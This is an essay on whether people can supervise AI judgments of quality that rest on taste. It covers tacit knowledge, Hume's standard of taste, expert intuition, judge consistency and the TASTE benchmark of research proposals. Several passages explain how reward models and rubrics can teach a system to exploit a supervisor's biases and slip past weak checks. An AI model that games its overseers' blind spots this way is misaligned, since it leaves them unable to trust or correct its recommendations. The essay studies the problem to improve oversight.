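# Can supervisors evaluate AI decisions that rest on taste?

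## What a taste judgment is and why it is hard to supervise

A taste judgment is a judgment of quality that a competent judge can make but cannot fully justify by stated criteria. An editor makes one when she picks the better of two drafts, as does a curator when he names the painter of an unsigned panel. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use "taste" to describe how editors, reviewers, hiring committees and grant panels choose which untested ideas deserve attention. AI systems now make judgments of all these kinds. A supervisor, who may be a person or a group, still has to decide whether those judgments are good.

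Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two research proposals. Both are competent, fit the budget, and have no obvious mistakes. An AI system reads them and recommends A over B. When the programme officer asks why, the only reason it can give is that A is more promising. A language model can generate paragraphs of reasons on request, but if those reasons would apply about as well to B, they don't help the officer evaluate the recommendation. She has to fund one of the proposals, and she can't tell whether the recommendation is based on good judgment or is a guess.

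### Knowing without being able to tell

A missing explanation does not necessarily discredit a judgment, because people who plainly know what they are doing often cannot explain how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on the observation that we know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cycling. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually cannot say how she keeps her balance, and may even have a completely wrong idea of it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains that at speed v and angle of imbalance α, the rider must steer towards the side on which she is falling, into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorising that rule. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person can do but that the person cannot fully put into words.

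Recognition works the same way and is closer to taste. Most people can pick a familiar face out of thousands, but any description they give would fit millions of strangers. Polanyi mentions that British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from slides of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the composite could serve only as one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

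Polanyi distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A doctor who reads a chest X-ray attends to the lung (focal awareness) and relies on many shadows and edges that she does not attend to individually (subsidiary awareness). She knows these details mainly through what they show together. If she focuses on them one by one, they stop working as clues, much as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and Polanyi grants that this may help in training. But he holds that such analysis is always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment still has to find the knack of combining them. Teachers cannot put that knack into words, so they use examples and supervised practice until the pupil discovers it for himself.

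The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary published in 1949. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but could not identify the shock syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result and then, as Polanyi reports, confirmed it. The experimenters could verify the subjects' knowledge without their help because they knew which syllables preceded a shock, but the programme officer has no known answer for A and B to check against.

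Polanyi applied this to science. He thought no rules can account for how anyone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. Good judges, lucky guessers and prejudiced judges can all be unable to give reasons, so the system's failure to give them doesn't count for or against its recommendation of A. Polanyi claimed only that intuition was a skill for "scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right", and his theory can't be used to determine how good that chance is for a particular judge.

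### Whether taste can be wrong

We can measure that chance only if a guess can be right or wrong. The philosopher David Hume begins his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* with the sceptic's argument that judgments of taste can't be wrong. A sentiment, meaning a feeling of liking or dislike, refers to nothing outside itself, so a thousand different sentiments about one poem can all be right, whereas an opinion refers to a fact, so exactly one of a thousand different opinions on a subject is true. If "A is more promising" only expresses a liking, it can't be mistaken, and the programme officer has nothing to check.

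Hume replies that nobody believes tastes are equal when the gap in quality is wide. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. This is a good reply, but it is weakest where supervisors most want help. Hume concedes that people do accept the equality of tastes when the objects seem nearly equal, as two competent proposals in the same funding round may well be.

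Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show that one palate can be finer than another. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the two men's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though harder to prove.

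Hume describes the qualified judge as having good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture), practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Such people are rare, and Hume holds that their joint verdict is the true standard of taste.

Hume thinks this shift from assessing works to assessing judges is progress, because whether somebody has good sense and lacks prejudice is a question of fact, open to evidence and argument. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AI between verifying an output by examining the output itself and verifying it by examining the process that produced it. An officer who can't assess the two proposals can still investigate the system that chose between them.

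Critics doubt that Hume gains much by defining good art through the verdicts of true judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators tended to accuse him of arguing in a circle by defining the best art as whatever true judges endorse and true judges as whoever endorses the best art. His five qualities of a true judge break the circle because they identify judges without reference to the art they endorse. More recent commentators see a regress instead, since someone must now judge whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and whether the critic has made the right comparisons. The regress seems real, but it affects some qualities more than others. It takes no taste to find out whether a judge has read two hundred proposals or has a friend among the applicants, and one can test delicacy by planting a small flaw and seeing whether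 the judge notices it, but good sense is much harder to certify from outside.

An AI judge raises a problem that Hume had no reason to consider. Hume thought true judges could speak for everyone because the principles of taste are nearly the same in all human beings, even if defects and prejudices obscure them. An AI system may have more practice and make more comparisons than any critic, if reading counts as practice, without sharing that common nature. It might then have the delicacy to detect the leather in the wine, but its preference for or against leather might have no authority for anyone else.

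Even fully qualified judges sometimes differ. Hume allows for differences of temperament and culture in which neither side is at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Scholars disagree about how much difference Hume allows, and some read his judges as ideal figures who never diverge. Reading them as real, well-qualified people who sometimes diverge fits a supervisor's situation better. It also poses a problem for supervision, because when two good judges disagree over A and B, neither may be mistaken.

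### Three ways of being wrong

In the story of the cask, the key showed that the two men had tasted leather and iron, but not that leather and iron make a wine worse. People use the word "taste" both for detecting a quality and for judging whether it makes something better or worse. They also use it for forecasts, and error means something different in each of the three cases.

Some taste judgments are about a hidden fact. A connoisseur who attributes a painting to Rembrandt is wrong if Rembrandt didn't paint it, however many colleagues agree. Such a judgment has a ground truth, a correct answer to score it against, though the evidence for that answer may have vanished centuries ago.

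Later results can sometimes test a taste judgment. A scientist who says that an experiment will work is making a forecast, which may take weeks or decades to check. One failure does not show bad judgment, because a scientist who gives each of ten projects a 70 per cent chance of success should expect about three to fail. It therefore takes a series of cases to distinguish good judgment from guessing.

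Sometimes informed opinion itself sets the standard. No archival record or laboratory test could show that a poem is good. A judgment of the poem is wrong if it departs from what practised and unprejudiced readers would settle on, perhaps over generations. Hume points out that Homer was admired in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. If Hume is right, such agreement makes a verdict on the poem correct, whereas for the Rembrandt it is only evidence.

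"A is more promising" can mean that A is more likely to produce the result it aims at, which time will test. It can also mean that A's result would matter more, which depends largely on the informed opinion of the field. Or the recommendation may rest on a suspicion that B's preliminary data are unsound, and whether they are is a hidden fact that someone could investigate now. The judgment may also mix these meanings, and an officer who doesn't ask which one is at issue is likely to check the wrong thing. Researchers who score AI taste must also choose which one to measure. Gong and colleagues used the tier of the journal that published an idea as the right answer, and they call it a proxy for a field's evaluation, not the idea's true quality.

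### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

A supervisor may know what would count as an error and still not notice one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether people can safely hand AI safety research over to AI. Its distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks is useful here. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Most real work falls somewhere between the two.

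A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes an arrangement of pixels a bus, but almost anyone can supervise it at a glance. The same is true of recognizing a face, which is Polanyi's example. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group. They think models write well because people can judge prose reliably, and so provide a reliable training signal, without being able to specify what they are responding to.

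Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment on it is also systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research as hard to supervise, including deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing. The choice between A and B is a small instance of this.

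The word "systematically" matters because adding reviewers doesn't correct an error they all share. Peer reviewers often disagree. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies that put their agreement at a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. If all of that disagreement were noise, a supervisor could recruit more reviewers and let the errors cancel. But if every reviewer in a field overrates fashionable topics, a panel of fifty will favor those topics with more confidence than a panel of three. Science has often recovered from such errors because people built on a wrong idea and saw it fail, though Bowkis and colleagues note that this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. A foundation that funds A makes the choice only once and learns little about how B would have turned out.

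How hard a decision is to evaluate also depends on who is supervising. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that a specialist can check easily and an outsider cannot, and the programme officer may be the outsider. With poems, if qualified human opinion sets the standard, it is hard to see how human judgment as a whole could be systematically wrong. Only people who lack Hume's five qualities can be, and the supervisor may be one of them.

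How much this matters in practice is debatable. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic do not know how to evaluate research taste reliably, and he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much effort in 2025. He is still fairly relaxed about this, because decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, and models could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the findings. But time seems a poor measure of importance, since choosing A over B might take an afternoon and commit a laboratory for three years. Taste is also hard to separate from other work. Bowkis and colleagues observe that tasks which look crisp are full of small judgment calls, such as which behaviours to test a model for and how to read an ambiguous result. Filtering many findings also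 takes taste, unless some crisp test can identify the interesting ones.

### Accepting a decision and training the judge

So far, the programme officer has only had to accept or reject a single recommendation. She can take her time, call a colleague, or fund neither proposal. Many supervisors also help train the system through their verdicts, often without thinking of this as a separate job. If the foundation records each time an officer overrules the AI, and the developer uses those records to improve it, her opinion of A and B also affects recommendations about proposals she will never see.

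Developers commonly use reward models and rubrics to turn verdicts into training. A reward model learns from many verdicts to predict which outputs judges prefer. Developers then use its score in place of judges' verdicts when they train another model. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring an answer. A person or a model applies it item by item, and the total can serve as a grade for one answer or as a training signal.

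Polanyi's problem affects reward models and rubrics differently. A reward model learns from examples, somewhat as the pupils Polanyi describes do, so nobody has to state the criteria, but it can pick up the judges' unstated prejudices along with their unstated skill. A rubric can be inspected, but it leaves out whatever nobody managed to write down. Leike suggests writing a rubric carefully, optimising against it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit. This assumes that someone can recognise the exploitation when it happens.

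A wrong verdict also does different damage in the two jobs. If the officer wrongly accepts A, the foundation wastes one grant, but if she supplies the same verdict as training, the system learns to produce more of what misled her. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after training on human feedback will be the kind people fail to spot, and that systems trained against one reward model will share its biases. If the officer has a weakness for confident prose, a few hundred of her verdicts will teach the system to favour confidently written proposals. When it then recommends A, she will find A convincing, but her agreement is almost worthless as a check because the same weakness produced both the recommendation and the approval. A colleague who finds confident prose irritating would be more likely to catch the mistake, provided the developer had not trained the system on his verdicts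 too.

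## When an expert's unexplained judgment can be trusted

Before a supervisor asks a colleague for a second opinion, or trains a system on his verdicts, she needs some reason to trust his judgment. He may be no better at explaining it than she is. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far to trust experts' unexplained judgments, and the most useful answer comes from Kahneman and Klein (2009), who began on opposite sides. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they report that they expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time.

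Gary Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two under time pressure as the researchers had guessed. The commanders imagined carrying out that option and acted on it unless they saw a problem. They could do this because they had more than ten years of fires to draw on. Daniel Kahneman's formative experience gave him less reason to trust experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and he felt that he came to know them and could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman still had the feeling of insight after learning this, and he named it the illusion of validity.

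### Regular cues and honest feedback

Both men accept a definition of skilled intuition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in the expert's memory, and that memory supplies the answer. Intuition, in Simon's words, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". So an intuition can be skilled only if the environment contains cues that reliably indicate whatever the expert is judging, and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The expert need not be able to name the cues, as Polanyi would expect.

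Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. When researchers asked them about particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues were real signs of infection, and a nurse on such a ward sees many sick infants and soon learns whether she was right.

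A trader who picks stocks gets plenty of practice and quick feedback, but probably has no cues to learn from. If public information reliably showed which stocks would rise, their prices would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting seems equally hopeless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure more to the difficulty of the task than to the experts.

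An environment can have valid cues and still be highly uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she gets better at recognising favourable bets, and the same could be true of someone who picks research projects.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that experts' performance depends largely on the kind of task they face. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found real expertise in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, chess masters, test pilots and accountants, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, intelligence analysts, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, add weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers to the successes. When people in these three jobs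 give an event a 70 per cent chance, it happens about 70 per cent of the time.

This list should make the programme officer who must choose between proposals A and B uncomfortable, because her job is most like those of the admissions officer and the personnel selector. They choose people from written applications and wait years to see how those people turn out.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be expert with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Skill in one task can make a professional overconfident in a related one. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced.

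Feedback can also mislead even when it is prompt and plentiful. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked". Grant-making may be a mildly wicked environment. If the officer funds A and A's team then publishes good papers, she will feel she chose well, but her money helped pay for the papers.

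Kahneman and Klein hold that people with enough talent will eventually develop skill wherever cues are valid and feedback is good. The baseball scouts they mention are a difficult case for this claim. Scouts had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, yet they often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Perhaps their feedback was worse than it seemed. Either way, an expert can't have acquired the skill without valid cues and good feedback, but may have had both and still learned the wrong lesson.

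### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein think experts mostly can't feel the difference between an intuition that comes from skill and one that doesn't. A well-known puzzle asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but "10 cents" comes to mind at once and feels right, and about half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave that answer.

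People's confidence tends to depend on how consistent their evidence is, rather than how good it is, so evidence that is both redundant and weak makes them overconfident. Five enthusiastic letters about proposal A will strongly convince the officer of its merit, even if all five writers heard about the work from the same person. Her colleagues are then likely to believe her more than they should, because she will sound certain.

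Klein's experts seem less prone to this. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists often refuse to give opinions outside their own area, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly for their errors. So confidence may carry some information in occupations that already meet the two conditions. It carries little information elsewhere, especially where a supervisor has nothing else to go on.

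### Giving a judge the same wine twice

For many taste judgments, nobody can say whether valid cues exist, because there is no agreed answer to compare the judgments with. A supervisor can still check whether the judge gives the same verdict when shown the same item again without being told it is a repeat.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed tests from 2005 to 2008 in which each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10 per cent of them kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

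If a judge gives the same bottle both a bronze and a gold, at least one of those medals is a mistake by the judge's own standard, and a supervisor can see that without a theory of good wine. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes a formal test of this kind of consistency and applies it to a major competition. Few judges pass, and many of those who fail have vast professional experience, so experience doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes.

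Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. That fits Hume's point that people agree tastes are unequal when the gap in quality is wide. It also suggests using judges mainly to screen out bad work, since a judge who does that reliably may still be close to useless for ranking good work.

The result applies to judges in those conditions. Thirty wines is a lot for one flight, and someone who tastes three over dinner might do better. Doctors working from written cases were more consistent. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates were within 10 percentage points in 62 per cent of the repeated cases, but more than 20 points apart in 13 per cent.

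### Telling good from bad, and doing it twice

A judge could pass Hodgson's test by giving every wine a silver medal. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed a measure that also rewards a judge for distinguishing between items. It divides the variance of a judge's ratings across different items by the variance across repeats of the same item. They named it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, partly after the statistician William Cochran. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) explains that Cochran had independently suggested a similar ratio for comparing ways of recording responses.

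Suppose three judges each score three proposals out of ten, then score them again a month later, when they have forgotten their first scores. Suppose also that Proposal 1 really is the best and Proposal 3 the worst.

| Judge | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Variance across proposals | Variance across repeats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, 7 | 6, 4 | 3, 1 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
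| Ben | 8, 4 | 3, 7 | 6, 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Carla | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Anna's average scores are 8, 5 and 2. Their variance is 9, which the formula multiplies by the number of repeats, two, to get 18. The scores within each of her pairs differ by two points, so the variance within each pair is 2 and her ratio is 18 divided by 2, or 9. Ben's averages are 6, 5 and 4. Their variance is 1, which the formula doubles to 2. The scores within each of his pairs differ by four points, so the variance within each pair is 8 and his ratio is only 0.25. Over a large set of proposals, a judge who scored at random would have a ratio near 1.

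Carla has the same ratio as Anna, although she ranks the proposals in exactly the wrong order. Perhaps she dislikes unfamiliar ideas and marks down the most original work every time. This doesn't affect the ratio, which uses only her own scores. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens.

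*Criteria for performance evaluation* tested whether consistent judges are also accurate, using tasks with known answers. Twenty students did timed mental arithmetic, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target. The golfers' ratios were calculated only from how far each ball rolled, without using the target's location. Even so, the golfers' ranking by ratio correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the students, the correlation was 0.46.

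Mellers and colleagues found something similar when they started with proven forecasters. They tested "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2 per cent of large forecasting tournaments, on how consistently they interpreted phrases such as "likely" and how far apart they placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible". The superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates.

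This is encouraging, but golfers all know where the hole is and are trying to reach it. In matters of taste, a judge may be aiming at something else. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to stop relying on a judge, but a high one only means the judge has passed a first test. Agreement with other judges is a natural second test.

A supervisor can repeat a question more easily with an AI system than with a person, because a person tends to remember a striking proposal, while the system can start with no record of its last answer. But a developer can also set a language model to choose the most probable next word at every step, and then it will give nearly the same answer to the same question whether or not there is any judgment behind it. The supervisor learns more by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request or the order in which proposals A and B are listed.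 If the system then switches from A to B, its preference for A had little to do with the proposals.

### Judges and formulas

An unreliable judge may still know something, and a long line of research has studied how to extract that knowledge. It began with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

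Some of the outcomes predicted in this literature were matters of opinion. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives the example of how highly a university's faculty would rate its new PhDs. A formula that combined test scores, grades and ratings of reference letters predicted the faculty's ratings better than people who were supposed to be skilled at it.

Later evidence is slightly more favorable to clinicians. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were better in 63, clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that the clinicians were incompetent, because most of these tasks offered only weak and uncertain cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. People are good at finding strong, simple cues when they get enough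 experience and feedback, but they are bad at noticing weak cues and weighing them consistently.

Meehl's formulas needed a record of correct answers, which a supervisor of taste judgments usually lacks. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could improve on a judge without such a record. He reanalysed data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used personality-test profiles of 11 scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed it depended on subtle patterns among the scores that a simple weighted sum would miss.

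For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula from the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then checked the psychologists and their formulas against the diagnoses, and for 25 of the 29 psychologists the formula was more accurate. The advantage persisted when he built the formulas on some patients and tested them on others. Even when built on only a tenth of the patients, the formula was more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons.

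According to Goldberg, a formula can be more accurate than the judge it copies because it applies the judge's usual policy the same way every time. A psychologist who is bored, tired or distracted will rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and this variation can only reduce accuracy.

Goldberg made this precise with an equation from earlier work on judgment. Measure accuracy as the correlation between ratings and true diagnoses. Let E be how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, J how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and G how closely the two weighted sums agree. Let C be the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so that a positive C means the judge has picked up something real that no weighted sum contains. Then:

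Accuracy of the judge = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

Accuracy of the formula = G × E

Replacing the judge with the formula removes the term containing C and the factor J, which is less than 1 for any judge who is noisy or who departs from a weighted sum. For the typical psychologist in the study, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, J was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Removing J raised accuracy by about 0.07, and removing the C term lowered it by a little under 0.05. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.31.

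That is a small improvement. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists did better, at 0.35. Building a formula from that average added nothing, as one would expect if averaging had already cancelled most of the errors. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. Still, the effect seems to hold in other studies. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) found that the advantage of such models grew when they corrected the earlier studies for flaws in measurement.

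Removing noise may not be the whole explanation. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that formulas with random weights could outpredict real judges, as long as someone had first set the direction of each cue correctly. If so, the success of Goldberg's formulas may come less from each psychologist's policy than he thought, and more from the general robustness of adding cues together. The expert's contribution would then be knowing which cues to look at and whether more of each is better or worse.

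Taste is hard to replace with a formula because a formula needs a list of cues, and people with taste have trouble providing one. A formula also reproduces any prejudice that the judge applies consistently, as do AI models trained on human choices.

### What a formula leaves out

Defenders of expert judgment reply that formulas miss rare but decisive cues. Meehl himself supplied the standard example. A formula might predict very well whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. No one would have put broken legs in the formula, because they almost never come up.

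Goldberg's result doesn't answer this, because his psychologists saw only the 11 numbers that the formula used. Meehl's review is more relevant, because in several of the studies it covers, the clinicians had extra information and still failed to beat the formula. One possible reason is that people who are free to make exceptions make too many, treating minor details as grounds for overriding the formula.

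But averages are a poor way to look for rare events. If a decisive cue turns up in one case out of two hundred, an expert who always catches it will hardly look better in a correlation than one who misses it. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice anomalies as a mark of genuine expertise, and cite physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category. In research funding the anomaly may matter most, because a foundation can misrank a dozen ordinary proposals and still succeed if it recognises the strange one that starts a new field.

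One compromise is to let a formula handle ordinary cases while a person watches for exceptions. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, but they also cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. The person watching for exceptions may therefore miss them.

### What an AI system has had the chance to learn

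Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, and the formulas they discuss were short lists of weights. A modern AI system picks up cues that nobody listed, as a nurse does, and like a formula it doesn't get tired. But it isn't automatically as consistent as a formula, since a language model's verdict can change with the wording of the question. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions still seem the right ones to apply, because it is hard to see how any judge could learn to recognise quality without valid cues and some signal of when it was right.

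AI systems rarely lack practice, because developers can show them more drafts or proposals than a person could read in a lifetime. Slow feedback also matters less than it does for people. A human funder has to wait ten years to see how a project turns out, but a developer can train a system on twenty-year-old proposals and their results all at once. The main doubts about an AI system are therefore whether the cues are valid and whether the feedback concerns the quality the supervisor cares about.

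An AI's unexplained judgment is probably most trustworthy on everyday prose, which people can judge reliably, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Whether a system trained on people's choices has also learned what makes a fine poem depends on who those people were. If few of them read poetry, the system has had extensive training, but from people poorly suited to judging poems.

Academic publishing has many past decisions with recorded outcomes, such as the journal tiers that Gong and colleagues used. A system trained on these gets feedback on what editors accept. That feedback helps an author decide where to submit a paper, but it's weaker evidence about which ideas are important.

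Many of the labels on museum paintings are the opinions of earlier experts, so a system trained to attribute paintings can score very well by learning to repeat their mistakes. This weakens the case for trusting its unexplained judgments, even though museums can supply thousands of labelled images and a painter's habits may well leave regular traces in them.

Choosing research directions is the hardest of these cases. Old proposals can provide some outcomes, but mainly for funded projects, and the field will have changed since. Kahneman and Klein say that building a useful algorithm requires, among other things, a reliable, measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A proposal for a new line of research is likely to meet none of these conditions, and the more original it is, the further it will fall short of the last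 two.

Expertise is fractionated, so a system that writes clear summaries and catches errors in budgets may still be poor at judging research proposals. The programme officer has probably seen her system do those first two tasks well, which will incline her to trust it when it recommends A. Kahneman and Klein observe that the limits of an expert's skill are hard to see, both for the expert and for people watching. She would learn more by asking the developer how the system's choices between research proposals were judged during training. If a paid rater skimmed both proposals and picked the one that sounded better, the system has practised predicting raters' choices, and its preference for A is mostly a prediction of what such a rater would pick.

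## Checking a judgment against other experts

The programme officer can show both proposals to an experienced colleague without telling him which one the AI recommended. If he also prefers A, she will probably feel reassured, but two people choosing by coin toss would agree about half the time. A colleague who shares the AI's blind spots will agree with it even when it is wrong.

Inter-rater agreement is how often two judges reach the same verdict when they rate the same items independently. It is easy to measure and needs no ground truth, so researchers who study taste rely on it heavily.

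### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that each of two experts picks it with probability p. If their errors are independent, they are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². They agree in both cases, so:

Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a is the rate at which two experts agree, each expert's chance of being right is p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Experts who agree 77 per cent of the time would each be right about 87 per cent of the time, and those who agree only 53 per cent of the time would each be right about 62 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 62 per cent is poor for one expert, but the majority of 25 such experts would be right nearly nine times in ten if their errors really were independent.

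The formula gives the same agreement for p and for 1 − p, so two experts who were each right only 13 per cent of the time would also agree on 77 per cent of pairs. Accuracy that low seems implausible for most subjects, but less so for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically wrong.

Shared error weakens the inference more. Two experts might judge 100 pairs of proposals. In 54 pairs, exactly one proposal uses a fashionable method, and both experts choose it for that reason. For each of the other 46, each expert tosses a coin, and they agree on 23, which makes 77 agreements. If the fashionable proposal is better half the time, these experts have no skill, yet they agree as often as the experts who were right 87 per cent of the time.

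If we don't assume independence, we can infer very little from 77 per cent agreement. In every 100 pairs, one expert must be right in each of the 23 disagreements, but both could be right or both wrong in all 77 agreements, so their average accuracy could be anything from 11.5 to 88.5 per cent. Low agreement is more informative. If two experts agree on only 53 pairs in 100, one of them is wrong on each of the other 47, so their average accuracy can't be above 76.5 per cent. Agreement rates are therefore more useful for identifying unreliable judges than for confirming that judges are reliable, at least where a right answer exists.

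### Building a test out of expert preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two research proposals, which is almost exactly the programme officer's problem. The proposals are about AI safety, research into preventing harm from AI systems. Much of this work concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check the proposals against results. *TASTE* instead uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answers, as does a recent dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

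The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for an Anthropic fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted those proposals. After discarding some questions and adding others, the team had 45. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The team thought this improved their quality, but it probably also made them more alike.

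Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their ratings for each question. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on those questions before revising its scores.

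Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a good design because one partner may simply have persuaded the other. Something similar seems to happen in grant panels. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, earlier studies found that panel discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable.

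| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53 to 68 per cent. The last row of the table shows that agreement across all judgments fell from 53 to 49 per cent after discussion. It rose only among strong-confidence judgments, which supplied 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

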